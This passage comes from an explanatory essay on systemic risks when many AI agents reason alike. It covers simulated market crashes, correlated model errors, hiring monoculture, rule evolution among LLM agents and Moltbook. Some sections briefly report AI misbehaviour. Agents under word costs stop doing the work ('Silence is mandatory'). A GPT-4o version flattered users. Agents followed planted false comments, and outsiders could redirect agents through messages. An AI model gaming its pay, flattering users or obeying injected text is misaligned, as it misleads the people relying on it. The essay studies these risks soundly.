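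The freeze worked better because it responded to any unusually sharp fall within a minute and blocked the agents' new orders without calling the language model. But it also sometimes stops agents when nothing is wrong. In a calm hour, it halted 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times.

Loss limits helped only if they stopped the agent from trading. When Wang and Saxena instead had each agent sell its shares after losing 3 per cent, 400 of 450 shocks cut the share price by more than half. A stop-loss order like this might be sensible for one investor, but it is dangerous when everybody uses one, because each round of sales pushes more of them past their limit.

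When the agents decided every minute instead of every four, the outside crash deepened from 17.3 to 35.9 per cent, because they sold repeatedly before other traders could absorb the earlier sales. Spreading out their decisions helped when there were 400 agents. If each had its own cycle of between one and ten minutes, the headline caused a crash of at least 5 per cent in 13 per cent of runs, instead of in all of them. With 600 agents, it still caused a crash of that size in 97 per cent of runs.

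These numbers are for a thinly traded share, and all the agents in a run read the same headline and usually followed one model's decisions. In a market five times deeper, it took about 1,500 agents to cause a crash. Robinhood, an American broker, had reported more than 150,000 accounts with AI agents by September 2026, but they would not all trade the same share. The simulation also makes freezes look safer than they may be, because its traders who know the true value never stop buying, whereas many real buyers stopped in 2010. Freezing agents that would otherwise sell is probably useful, but if buyers' agents follow the same rule, a freeze could remove the buyers needed for a recovery.

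According to Wang and Saxena, the Bank of England warned in mid-2026 that autonomous agents could trigger a market meltdown. In June, Democrats on a US House committee sent the SEC's chair 13 questions about AI trading agents, including whether the agents' decisions might be correlated.

### Stopping agents where there is no exchange

Most of the things AI agents might buy, such as hotel rooms, advertising and spare parts, do not trade on an exchange that could halt all trading at once. Some financial markets also lack a common halt. In October 2025, after President Trump threatened new tariffs on China, cryptocurrency prices fell so sharply that exchanges automatically closed more than $19 billion of positions held with borrowed money. Cryptocurrencies traded on many platforms around the world, and no authority could pause them all while traders found out what was happening.

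One substitute is to put limits on each agent. American brokers must already block orders that exceed preset limits, and firms that use trading algorithms in the European Union must be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once. But Wang and Saxena examined the published code of seven trading systems based on language models and found that none had a loss or position limit outside the model. These were research systems that could not place real orders, so anyone who connected one to a broker would need to add such limits.

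A legal duty to have limits isn't enough if the limits don't work. In 2012 faulty software at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. While the orders kept going out, staff tried to fix a problem they didn't yet understand, and made it worse by removing new code from the servers where it was working correctly. A switch that stopped all orders would have been safer than a quick repair.

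Companies that handle many agents' transactions could also slow those transactions down. Banks in the United Kingdom may delay a payment by up to 72 hours if they suspect fraud, and a payment company could hold unusually large purchases by agents until a person confirms them. AI model suppliers might notice even earlier that thousands of customers' agents had started doing the same thing. But a supplier that could stop all those agents would have great power over other people's businesses, and it still couldn't stop agents running on a customer's own copy of an open-weight model.

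Cancelling transactions afterwards works less well outside finance. An exchange can reverse a share trade by changing its records, but nobody can give back a night in a hotel or make a stranger forget a confidential message.

For ordinary trade, a limit on quantity may be better than a halt. Suppose 500 pharmacies each order 100 packs of a medicine a week from a wholesaler that has 100,000 packs. Then a false rumour of a shortage prompts every pharmacy's AI agent to order 12 weeks' supply. The first 83 orders would almost empty the warehouse within seconds, causing a real shortage for the other 417 pharmacies. If the wholesaler stopped all sales, patients might go without. If it instead required a person's approval for anything above twice a pharmacy's usual weekly order, all 500 pharmacies could each buy 200 packs immediately, and the wholesaler would have time to find out that the rumour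 was false.

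## What is lost when many agents reason alike?

A false rumour could empty the medicine wholesaler's warehouse because every pharmacy's agent believed it. If the agents' judgment had varied and only one in 20 had believed it, they would have ordered 77,500 packs in total, fewer than the 100,000 the wholesaler had.

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out in 1785 how much a group can gain from independent judgment. Suppose each juror has the same probability p of reaching the right verdict, and one juror's mistake does not make another's more likely. If p is above one half, a majority is more likely to be right than any single juror, and its chance of being right approaches 100 per cent as the jury grows. With p = 0.6, three jurors are all right 21.6 per cent of the time and exactly two are right 43.2 per cent, so the majority is right 64.8 per cent of the time. This rises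 to 75 per cent with 11 jurors and 98 per cent with 101. If p is below one half, adding jurors makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

Now suppose the jurors all copy their foreman in 68 per cent of cases and think for themselves in the rest. Each juror is still right 60 per cent of the time, but the jury of 101 is right only 72 per cent of the time. No jury of this kind, however large, could be right more than 73 per cent of the time.

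### How many judges is a crowd of copies worth?

The effective number of independent judges measures this loss. If N judges' errors all have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average judgment is σ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N. A smaller group of n independent judges would have a variance of σ²/n. The two groups are equally reliable when n equals

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

Ten judges count as ten independent judges if the correlation between them, ρ, is 0, and as one if it is 1. At ρ = 0.68 they count as 10/7.12, or about 1.4. Adding more judges hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is about 1.5 here.

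The figure of 1.4 for ten language-model forecasters comes from *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026). The paper uses a formula from survey sampling, where people from the same neighbourhood often give similar answers. Ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, each received $100 to bet on which of two answers to a question was true. The correlation between the copies' errors was 0.70, which made the ten equivalent to 1.38 independent judges. In a separate test of four small models, copies of the same model had an average correlation of 0.68, which gives 1.42. The market of ten was right 67.6 per cent of the time and a single copy 70.2 per cent, a difference well within the margin of error. Markets with 20 or 40 copies did no better.

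The agents answered questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, rather than making forecasts. People's errors on such questions would probably be correlated too, but the study had no human group for comparison. Errors also tend to coincide on any test where some questions are harder than others. The result is good evidence that copies add little to one another on this test, but the effective number could be quite different for agents that predict elections or wheat prices.

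### How alike are different models?

Using several companies' models helps less than one might hope. Begin and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.40 between the errors of different models, so ten agents with that correlation would be worth only 2.2 independent judges. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a larger 2025 study, of more than 350 language models, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer about 60 per cent of the time. If they had chosen at random among three wrong answers, they would have agreed a third of the time. Another 2025 study found that such agreement increases with capability.

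Some of the similarity comes from the last stages of training, when developers adjust a model towards responses that people prefer. Begin and colleagues compared versions of Tulu 3, a family of models whose developers released the intermediate stages, before and after this step. The correlation between copies' errors rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one. But the larger model's accuracy also rose, from 68 to 78 per cent. This training helps someone who consults one agent, and its drawback appears only when people rely on many agents to check or balance one another.

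Giving agents different instructions can restore some variety. When Begin and colleagues assigned the ten copies different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, the correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.44 with no measurable loss of accuracy. The differences that people pass to their agents may therefore offer some protection. Making the copies' answers more random reduced the correlation further, to 0.21, but accuracy fell to 62 per cent. Random errors cancel when there are enough copies, but randomness doesn't give the copies new information.

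### Two firms and one hiring algorithm

Shared judgment can do harm even when it is more accurate than the judgment it replaces. Suppose two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool, in which one candidate is outstanding and the rest are equally ordinary. Each firm's own recruiter has a 60 per cent chance of recognising her, independently of the other recruiter. A hiring algorithm that both firms can buy has an 80 per cent chance, but it gives both the same answer. The firms choose in random order, and a firm that fails to recognise her hires someone else.

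| Who evaluates the candidates | Firm 1 hires her | Firm 2 hires her | Either firm hires her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms' own recruiters | 42% | 42% | 84% |
| The algorithm for Firm 1, a recruiter for Firm 2 | 56% | 36% | 92% |
| The algorithm for both | 40% | 40% | 80% |

Firm 1 does better with the algorithm whatever Firm 2 does. The algorithm raises Firm 1's chance of hiring the candidate from 42 to 56 per cent if Firm 2 uses a recruiter, and from 36 to 40 per cent if Firm 2 uses the algorithm. The same is true for Firm 2, so both buy the algorithm, and each has a 40 per cent chance instead of the 42 per cent it would have if both used recruiters. Two recruiters both miss the candidate only 16 per cent of the time, but when the firms share an algorithm, both miss her whenever it does.

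Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved a general version of this result for two firms that rank all the candidates. Under two conditions, however accurate the recruiters are, there is some more accurate algorithm that both firms would adopt even though it leaves them worse off in total. The first condition is that when two equally accurate recruiters disagree about who is best, a recruiter's first choice is on average better than his second. This matters because a firm that hires second from a shared ranking always has to take the second choice, while a firm with its own ranking often still gets its first. The other condition is that the firm hiring second does better when the firm before it used a less accurate ranking. The loss doesn't require a disaster like the single disease that can destroy a farming monoculture.

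The loss can be small, and it disappears if the algorithm is good enough. In the example above, both firms would gain from an algorithm that recognised the candidate more than 84 per cent of the time. Kleinberg and Raghavan describe a case with three candidates in which the shared algorithm reduces the value of the people the firms hire by about 4 per cent. In a case with three firms, each firm's result falls only from 0.552 to 0.551. Under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing an algorithm makes no difference.

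They left open how large the loss could become. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves that firms choosing selfishly always get at least half of the best achievable total value, for any number of firms and sources of advice. The paper calls this reassuring, although losing half would be serious. The guarantee assumes that no hire has negative value and, roughly, that every source is more likely to put two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. If sources can violate the second assumption without limit, the loss has no limit either. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover an algorithm that consistently ranks better candidates below worse ones, as it might if it penalised career breaks.

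### What applicants gain from a shared score

Applicants may see a shared algorithm differently from firms. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) models a large market in which all firms want the same qualities but applicants prefer different firms. Each firm makes offers to everyone whose estimated quality is above a cutoff, and each applicant accepts the offer they like best.

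If every firm makes its own estimate, an applicant needs only one high estimate to get a job. With many firms and errors that are rarely extreme, an applicant's highest estimate is a reliable guide to real quality, so firms together hire almost exactly the best people even though each firm judges poorly. If the firms share one estimate, some excellent applicants get no job because that one estimate is wrong, as in the two-firm example but on a larger scale.

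But Peng and Garg find that applicants on average get jobs they like more when firms share an estimate of each applicant than when firms make separate ones. An applicant who passes the cutoff under a shared estimate passes it at every firm, so he can take the job he wants most. Under separate estimates, he may get offers from only two of 25 firms and like neither much. The number of people without a job is the same in both cases because the number of openings is the same. A shared estimate also reduces the advantage of sending many applications. This matters in American college admissions, where people who sent 15 or more applications in 2021–22 were 2.5 times as likely to have attended a private school.

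These benefits assume that the shared estimate contains only random error. If it were biased against an ethnic group, every firm would reject the same people for the same bad reason. Peng and Garg say their results don't address that danger.

### Better models, shared mistakes

Researchers can measure collective error clearly in simulated financial markets, because they know what an asset is really worth. Ross and colleagues gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios that varied in the gap between price and value, recent price trends, volatility and analysts' opinions. They averaged each model's five answers to each scenario. They then removed the part of each model's trading explained by the gap between price and value, and compared what remained across all 21 pairs of models.

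More capable pairs of models had more strongly correlated remainders, whether Ross and colleagues measured capability by a knowledge test or by people's votes. Sharing a supplier made no significant difference. A single model's remainder had a variance of 0.021, and averaging over any number of models could not reduce it below 0.010. This implies a correlation of nearly one half, so by the effective-number formula even a huge crowd of such models would count as only about two independent traders.

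The link with capability is less certain than the statistics suggest, because each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the pairs are not independent. The remainder also includes reactions to price trends and analysts' opinions, which two sensible traders might share, so not all of it is error. Weaker models may react more erratically, which would lower their correlations without making them safer.

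Ross and colleagues next simulated a market for one share over 100 rounds. The share's true value started at $100, jumped to $120 and later dropped to $90. Some traders bought and sold at random, and the rest all used the same language model, which received a noisy estimate of the true value. They repeated the simulation with three different models. Prices followed the true value more closely as language-model traders replaced random ones. With no random traders left, the average error was between $1.33 and $2.10, and it was lowest for the model that traded most aggressively on the gap between the price and the estimated value. Here the agents' similarity did no harm, because they agreed on something that was roughly true.

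In another version, every agent received eight comments each round claiming that the estimate was 25 to 30 per cent too high. If the true value was $120 and the price was $100, an agent that believed the comments would value the share at about $90 and sell when it should have bought. When only language models traded, the pricing error was five to seven times as large as when only random traders did. One model traded in the right direction 42 per cent of the time, whereas all three models always did so when the comments were harmless and mixed.

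The false comments also told the agents to trade on the lower value, so the experiment partly tested obedience. Ross and colleagues did not test how people would respond to eight unanimous analysts. They also didn't compare a market of similar agents with one of varied agents, so the simulation doesn't directly test their claim that better models can create riskier systems. It does show that adding agents cannot correct an error that they all get from the same source. Mixing models might not have helped either, since all three models went wrong.

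### When people need to agree

In some situations, people do best by doing what everyone else does, such as when choosing which side of the road to drive on. Similarity among agents can help in these situations, and also when their shared judgment is right. It is harmful when a group relies on some members to catch the others' mistakes, or when everyone tries to buy or sell the same thing at once.

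Agreement matters when people might rush to leave an investment fund. In *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper from May 2026, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues simulated a fund with 50 investors. Thirty of them could take out $1 each or stay. The fund had to sell assets at a loss to pay those who left, so staying paid less as more people left. In one version, an investor who stayed would get $1.10 if everyone else stayed, but 72 cents if the other 29 left. Staying was better than leaving if no more than 13 others left.

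Thirty Q-learning programs, which learned by trial and error like those in the pricing experiments, all left when the fund's prospects were below a certain level and all stayed when they were above it. Thirty copies of the language model DeepSeek R1 split, even though they had identical instructions and the lowest randomness setting. Some predicted that the others would choose what was best for everyone, so they stayed. Others predicted that the rest would be cautious, or considered the worst case, and left. If half of the 30 leave in the version above, those who stay get about 98 cents, and all of them would have done better if everyone had stayed.

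The programs that moved together did not always choose well. When Anand and colleagues added a risk that the fund would fail completely, the Q-learning programs left even when staying was better regardless of what the others did. They had learned to avoid staying after a few total losses, just as pricing programs can learn to avoid low prices after a few bad trials. The language models were hardly affected, because they calculated the average return.

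Giving each copy of DeepSeek slightly different information about the fund's prospects made the group more predictable. Every copy then assumed that the others would leave if their information was worse than some cutoff, and the share that left was close to what economic theory predicts. So identical models can disagree when a decision is finely balanced, and giving them different information can lead them to reason in the same way. But each copy decided only once and could not see the others leaving. In a real run on a fund, the first withdrawals might well have persuaded the undecided copies to follow.

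### Shared rules may matter more than shared models

Agents can also act alike because of the software around the model. In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, Kohli (2026) used 33 years of returns on 20 American shares to simulate AI agents that manage savings for many clients. He based the concentration of their suppliers on figures that gave one company about 80 per cent of worldwide chatbot use. The agents' opinions were equivalent to those of about two independent investors, however many clients they served. Even if no supplier had a significant market share, they would have been equivalent to those of only 3.5 investors, because different models' opinions were still correlated.

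These shared opinions led many clients to buy or sell the same individual shares. They did not cause selling across the whole market, because an agent with a low opinion of one share usually bought another. Market-wide selling came from automatic risk rules, such as halving a client's holdings after a 15 per cent loss or selling when prices became more volatile. Like the automatic pauses of 2010, these rules all responded to the same fall in prices. In the worst bouts of selling, prices moved 1.5 to 1.9 times as far as they did under a traditional automated adviser that held the same opinions but checked each client only once a month.

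Spreading clients among more suppliers changed the worst price falls by only 0.2 per cent. Three measures combined reduced those falls by 63 per cent, at no measurable cost to the clients: giving clients different thresholds, spreading their trades over several days and limiting the agents' total trading. Having more suppliers would still help protect against a hacked or faulty model, because one compromised supplier did 5.7 times as much damage at the current concentration as in a diversified market.

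Kohli is an independent researcher working alone, and part of the result may follow from how he built the simulation, which let an agent's opinions adjust a client's portfolio only modestly around a fixed share of equities. If thousands of real agents reacted to one alarming headline as Wang and Saxena's agents did, their shared opinions could also cause market-wide selling. But the study identifies a danger that can't be found by counting suppliers. Across 240 simulated economies, a warning measure based mainly on the agents' combined trades and recent returns explained 56 per cent of the variation in the worst selling during the next period, while the concentration of suppliers explained none of it.

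## Do rules among AI agents have time to be tested?

Unlike the automatic risk rules that can make thousands of investors sell together, most customs have no author. Hayek thought people could often rely on customs anyway, because earlier generations had in effect already tested them. He described this testing in *Law, Legislation and Liberty* and in his last book, *The Fatal Conceit* (1988).

Suppose people in one of several trading towns come to believe that a god punishes anyone who cheats a foreigner. They pay foreign merchants what they owe, without knowing that this is good for trade. Merchants prefer to do business there, and the town grows rich, feeds more children and attracts settlers. Some of its neighbours copy its customs, and others lose people to it. After a few generations most of the region pays its debts to foreigners, although hardly anyone could say why the custom spread.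 Vaughn (1999), in *Hayek's Implicit Economics*, describes institutions in Hayek's later work as stores of social learning that make up for what individuals don't know. Hayek thought religion had helped, because people who obeyed a rule out of faith kept it long enough for its benefits to appear.

This process works only if the towns differ, since nobody could have compared them if they had all adopted the custom in the same year. The custom also has to spread slowly enough for its effects to appear while some towns are still without it. Suppose the number of towns using a rule starts at one and doubles every ten years, and the rule does harm that takes 30 years to show. By then eight towns use it, and the rest of the region can avoid it. If the number doubled every year instead, all 1,000 towns in a region would have the rule after ten years, two decades before anyone saw the harm.

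### Does survival show that a rule is good?

The economist Viktor Vanberg (1986), in *Spontaneous Market Order and Social Rules*, objected that Hayek moves without explanation between two claims: that people follow a rule because it benefits them individually, and that a rule spreads because it benefits their group. Some rules benefit a group without benefiting the individuals who follow them.

Suppose two towns have 100 households each, and 80 are honest in the first but only 20 in the second. Honesty benefits the whole town but puts the honest household at a disadvantage. A cheating household leaves 1 + f households in the next generation, where f is the honest share of its town, and an honest household leaves 0.2 fewer. After one generation the honest share of the two towns combined rises from 50 to 53 per cent, because the mostly honest town grows faster. But within each town the honest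 share falls, from 80 to 78 per cent in the first and from 20 to 17 per cent in the second, because cheats leave more households than their honest neighbours. If nothing changes, cheats eventually take over both towns.

Richard Langlois, another economist, replies that group selection has always been about how individuals' behaviour interacts, so it doesn't conflict with explaining society through individuals. He is right, but the custom of honesty still lasts only if something inside the town, such as a court or a boycott, leaves cheats worse off than honest households.

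Even a rule that makes a group grow may be bad for its members. Hayek denied that survival proves a rule good, and remarked that cockroaches have also survived for a long time. *Hayek contra Pangloss on Evolutionary Systems* (Whitman 1998) uses such doubts to defend Hayek against the charge that he thought whatever evolves is for the best. *Was Hayek a Panglossian evolutionary theorist?* (Denis 2002) answers that the same passages, read in context, confirm the charge. Whitman seems right about what Hayek believed. But if bad rules can also survive, a rule's age is only weak evidence in its favour.

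Harmful customs can last a long time. For centuries, Chinese families crippled their daughters by binding their feet. The political scientist Gerry Mackie argued in 1996 that no family could easily stop alone, because its daughter would struggle to find a husband. Around 1900, reformers persuaded families to promise together that they would not bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet, and the custom largely disappeared within a generation. Hayek's view allows for this kind of reform, since he called for legislatures to correct bad precedent.

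### Rules that agents pass on

AI agents can go through many generations in an afternoon, so researchers can watch rules evolve among them. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had 12 agents play a game for 12 rounds, starting with 10 units each. In each round the agents met in pairs, and one agent in each pair could give units to the other, who received twice that amount. No two agents met twice, so a generous agent could be repaid only by others who knew its record. Donors saw what their partner had last given and what earlier agents in that chain of encounters had given, up to three steps back. Agents would finish with 10 units each if nobody gave anything, and with 30,720 on average if everyone always gave everything.

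The six richest agents then survived, and six new ones wrote their own strategies after reading the survivors'. Over ten generations, groups running Claude 3.5 Sonnet became much more cooperative on average, although two of the five runs failed. Gemini 1.5 Flash improved only slightly, and GPT-4o got worse in all five of its runs. Agents in the two failed Claude runs began by giving 44 and 47 per cent of their units, compared with 50 to 54 per cent in the other three, so a small initial difference may have decided the result. These models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

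In another version, agents could spend some of their holdings to reduce another agent's. This seemed to help Claude's agents. But Gemini's agents punished one another in 14 per cent of their encounters, and their groups became poorer. Giving agents the power to punish doesn't guarantee that punishment will fall mainly on cheats, as a group needs it to.

The experiment tests Vanberg's problem more directly than Hayek's theory, because agents competed within one group and there was no competition between groups. It also does not show how much selection contributed to the rise in generosity. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, so generosity might have risen even if survival had been random.

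*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which twenty agents answered arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. All ran Claude Sonnet 4.6, but with different instructions. They started with 1,000 units and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market a wrong answer cost 500 units, and in another each token an agent wrote cost one. When an agent went bankrupt, an altered copy of a successful agent's instructions replaced its own. The experiment also included a version with random survival. The agents never learned how the market paid them or how they were doing, so, like the people in the trading towns, they followed rules without knowing why the rules survived.

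At the start, the average agent in both markets lost more than 200 units a round, enough to bankrupt it in about five rounds. Accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent in the market where errors were expensive. It fell from 37 to 10 per cent in the market where words were expensive, because agents with instructions such as "Silence is mandatory" saved money by not working through the problem. When survival was random, accuracy rose from 38 to 67 per cent. That rise wasn't statistically significant, but it suggests that rewriting instructions may improve them without selection.

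The market that charged for words also lost most of its variety. In eight of its ten runs, all the agents left at the end descended from the same one of the 20 founders. If customers had then started rejecting wrong answers, few careful agents would have been left to select, and accuracy could have recovered only through new alterations. As with misleading sales pitches, the danger is greatest where customers can't check what they are paying for.

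### Conventions among copies of one model

Comparing groups is useful only if they develop different rules, and groups made up of copies of the same model may not. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) put 24 copies of a model in a group and had them meet in random pairs. At each meeting, both agents picked one of ten letters, and each gained 100 points if they matched or lost 50 if they didn't. Agents remembered only their last five meetings, and nobody told them they belonged to a group. With three of the four models tested, the whole group settled on one letter within about 15 rounds. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

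When the researchers repeated the experiment with the same model, some letters won far more often than others. In a version with only Q and M, agents running Llama 3.1 had no clear preference at first. But after two failed meetings, an agent that had just tried Q switched to M 85 per cent of the time, while one that had just tried M switched to Q only 45 per cent of the time. By the third meeting agents were choosing M 56 per cent of the time, and each success made them more likely to choose it again. Testing a single agent before it had met any others would not have revealed this bias. This is harmless with letters, but if a harmful rule had a similar advantage, a hundred isolated groups built on that model might nearly all adopt it, and comparing them would then tell us very little.

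The researchers also added agents that always used the other letter, to see how many it took to change an established convention. The share needed ranged from 2 per cent of the group, or one agent in 48, to 67 per cent, depending on the model and the letter. In a 2018 experiment with people, about 25 per cent was enough. A convention that one agent can overturn is easy to repair if it turns out badly, but just as easy for an attacker to replace.

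### Did agents on Moltbook form norms?

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026, let researchers look for norms outside the laboratory. Agents seemed to found a religion called Crustafarianism and to publish manifestos against humanity. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li (2026) examined how much of this the agents did on their own. Their software woke each agent at regular intervals, so Li treated irregular posting as a sign that a person had stepped in. Of 9,838 accounts with enough posts to judge, 15 per cent looked autonomous, 55 per cent looked human-influenced and the rest were unclear. None of the six most famous episodes clearly began with an autonomous agent. Timing is indirect evidence, but after an outage that forced owners to reconnect their agents, the accounts that had posted irregularly came back first, as Li's method would predict.

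Researchers disagree about whether the agents learned from one another. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and concluded that they responded to votes, converged on the norms of each community and enforced them. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) found almost no lasting influence. They compared the most and least popular of an agent's last ten posts with its next ten. The new posts were no closer to the popular ones than they would have been if the votes had been random. Agents' later posts also didn't become more like the posts they had commented on.

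One explanation is that agents sort themselves into groups without changing. In *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (2026), Li, Han and colleagues studied 42 forums over 100 days. Posts became clearly more alike in 12 forums and clearly less alike in eight, while the vocabularies of different forums drifted apart. Yet agents that stayed long did not change how they wrote. Newcomers mostly fitted their forum when they arrived, and those that fitted best stayed active longer. A forum can therefore seem to have a custom that none of its members learned there. Another possible explanation is that agents adapt to a conversation only while they are reading it. *Got a Secret?* (2026) notes that exposure alone can influence agents that have not adopted a community's norms, which might account for some of what Feng and colleagues saw.

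Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, found that risky instructions drew more disapproving replies than other instructions did. About 18 per cent of the 39,026 posts they examined contained language urging action, according to *Form Without Function* (2026). The disapproval may be the start of a norm, but the agents could also have been repeating safety training from before they joined. Disapproval also enforces a rule only if it changes behaviour, and the results of Li, Li and Zhou give reason to doubt that it does. Sorting at least keeps groups different, as Hayek's process requires, but these studies don't show that forums with better rules grew at the expense of others.

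### Making time for a test

*Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reports that the behaviour of agents on Moltbook depended mainly on a configuration file and very little on how others reacted to them. A company that runs thousands of agents could edit all their files within minutes, and a model supplier can change even more agents with one update. Outsiders may also be able to change many agents by posting messages, because many agents trust what they read. *When Agents Talk* (2026) warns that a few malicious people could affect large numbers of agents at once without the agents' owners knowing. Once every agent has changed, people can compare the new rule only with the past, when many other things were different too.

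Developers can keep a comparison group by releasing a rule in stages, for example by introducing it in ten separate marketplaces and leaving ten others alone. Leaving 5,000 of 100,000 agents on the old rule isn't enough if they trade with the other 95,000, because the new rule will affect them too.

Simulation is cheaper still. One run of Vallinder and Hughes's experiment cost between $0.09 and $10.21, so a hundred runs with the most expensive model would have cost about $1,000. If a rule goes badly wrong in one run out of 20, there is a 77 per cent chance that the problem won't appear in five runs, but less than a 1 per cent chance that it won't appear in a hundred. People can't test a human custom like this. A simulation, though, includes only the consequences its designers thought of.

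Developers can also reverse an update. In April 2025, OpenAI began to withdraw a new version of GPT-4o three days after release because it flattered users too much. Trials with a small number of users had not prevented the mistake, because those users had seemed to like the new version. Platforms can act quickly too. On Moltbook, four accounts produced 32 per cent of the comments, and their share fell to 0.5 per cent after the site intervened. Reversal is harder once a rule has become a convention among agents with different owners. In the letter game, an agent that went back to the old letter alone would lose 50 points at every meeting.

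How long a test must run depends on whom the rule harms. A rule that bankrupts agents may do so within minutes, so a short trial will expose it. Harm to people often takes as long to appear as it always did. If firms' agents all stopped giving work to beginners because software was cheaper, the shortage of experienced workers might not appear for ten years. Holding ten marketplaces back from adopting a rule for a month would reveal the bankruptcies but not the shortage.

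## What did trust and moral restraint do that prices and contracts could not?

Merchants look for honest partners because no contract can protect them completely. Suppose a bakery orders its winter flour from a mill. The contract gives the weight, price and delivery date, but it probably doesn't cover slightly damp flour or a flood that closes the road for a week. Writing a clause for every such case would take more time than the order is worth, and suing over a damp sack would cost more than the sack. So the bakery relies on the mill to put these problems right when nobody could force it to.

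The law professor Stewart Macaulay found that businesses depended on this kind of goodwill even for large orders. For *Non-Contractual Relations in Business* (1963), he interviewed 68 businessmen and lawyers, mostly from companies with plants in Wisconsin. One packaging manufacturer had checked its orders from several days in each of four years. In 60 to 75 per cent of the orders, it had never agreed on terms with the customer or had no binding contract, although the packaging carried the customer's design and could not be sold to anyone else. All ten purchasing agents who discussed cancellation expected to be able to cancel an order by paying the seller's main expenses, though the law also entitled the seller to its lost profit. None of the purchasing agents or sales managers had been in a contract dispute that went to trial.

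The businessmen Macaulay studied managed without lawyers because they had other ways to punish bad conduct. A buyer and a salesman might have dealt with each other for 25 years. Purchasing agents gossiped about suppliers at trade meetings, and some firms sent their suppliers report cards. Insisting on a detailed contract could do harm, because it signalled distrust and encouraged the other side to do only what the document required. Macaulay warned that his sample might be biased. He also noted that legal rights could influence a negotiation even if nobody mentioned them, so the businessmen may have trusted one another partly because courts existed.

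### How a few cheats can stop a trade

The economist Kenneth Arrow, who helped prove the welfare theorems, argued in a 1972 essay that every commercial transaction has an element of trust, according to reading notes on the blog *complex self* (2005). This is especially true of transactions that take time, because one side usually has to act first.

Suppose flour costs the mill 100 to produce and is worth 110 to the bakery, which pays in advance. At a price of 105, each side gains 5. Now suppose some mills take the money and deliver nothing, and the bakery can't tell which. If 5 per cent of mills cheat, an order is worth 0.95 × 110 = 104.50 to the bakery, so trade can continue at a slightly lower price. If 10 per cent cheat, it is worth only 99, which is less than the flour costs to produce. The honest mills stop selling, even though they are nine in ten, and the bakeries stop buying because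 only cheats are left.

In general, trade becomes impossible when the share of cheats exceeds 1 − cost/value, so a few cheats do the most damage where margins are thin. Someone, such as a bank, could reduce the loss by holding the payment until the flour arrives. If the bank charged a fee of 2, the trade would still happen, with a total gain of 8 instead of 10. Trust matters most where no such arrangement would work, for example when a patient can't judge whether a doctor's advice was sincere.

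A mill that cheats at a price of 105 earns 105 instead of 5. If the cheated bakery ordered every month and now leaves, the mill's lost profit takes 20 months to cancel the extra 100. If nine other bakeries hear the story and leave too, it takes only two months. Reputation can keep a selfish mill honest, but only if the mill plans to stay in business and its customers talk to one another.

The effect of trust on a whole economy is harder to measure. In 1997 Stephen Knack and Philip Keefer compared 29 market economies and found that annual growth was about 0.8 percentage points higher where the share of people who said most people can be trusted was 10 percentage points higher. But trusting countries also tend to have good courts, and prosperity may make people more trusting.

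### Conscience and personal ties

People can be honest even when nobody would find out and their reputation is safe. Adam Smith's explanation in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* was that people learn to judge themselves as others judge them, by imagining how a fair and well-informed observer, whom he called the impartial spectator, would see their conduct. A miller who gives short weight may escape his neighbours' blame but still know that he deserves it. Smith thought people wanted to deserve praise as well as receive it, and the wish to deserve it restrains them even when they are alone. He also thought this restraint could fail, because people are good at deceiving themselves about their motives.

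In *Economic Action and Social Structure* (1985), the sociologist Mark Granovetter argued that economists had treated people as though they dealt with strangers, while many sociologists had treated them as though they simply obeyed society's norms. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Social embeddedness* (2012), he credits "concrete personal relations" with creating trust and discouraging wrongdoing. On this view, a buyer's history with a salesman is a much better basis for trust than knowing that most people are honest. But close ties can also help people do wrong, since an embezzler needs his employer's trust and the members of a price-fixing ring need to trust one another.

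### Do markets build trust or use it up?

Montesquieu wrote in 1748 that commerce makes people's manners gentler, an idea now known as *doux commerce*. Smith told his students in the 1760s that the Dutch, the most commercial people in Europe, were also the most faithful to their word. He explained this by self-interest. A merchant who makes 20 contracts a day would lose more from a bad reputation than he could gain from cheating once, whereas ambassadors negotiate so rarely that cheating may benefit them. Some modern evidence supports the link between commerce and good conduct. Joseph Henrich and colleagues reported in 2001 that when people in 15 small-scale societies divided money with a stranger, those from societies with more market trade tended to offer more. This may be because trade made people fairer or because fairer societies found it easier to trade.

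Karl Polanyi was more pessimistic in *The Great Transformation* (1944). He argued that people had long traded within families, religions and communities that imposed obligations on them, and that treating labour and land as ordinary goods broke up these supports. A labourer who moves to wherever wages are highest leaves behind the neighbours who would have helped him or vouched for him. Polanyi also thought that societies resist this treatment of labour and land, for example through factory laws and trade unions. Negru points out in *Gifts and Markets* (2019) that gifts are still part of modern economies. She questions the common assumption, which she attributes to Polanyi among others, that markets replace gift economies.

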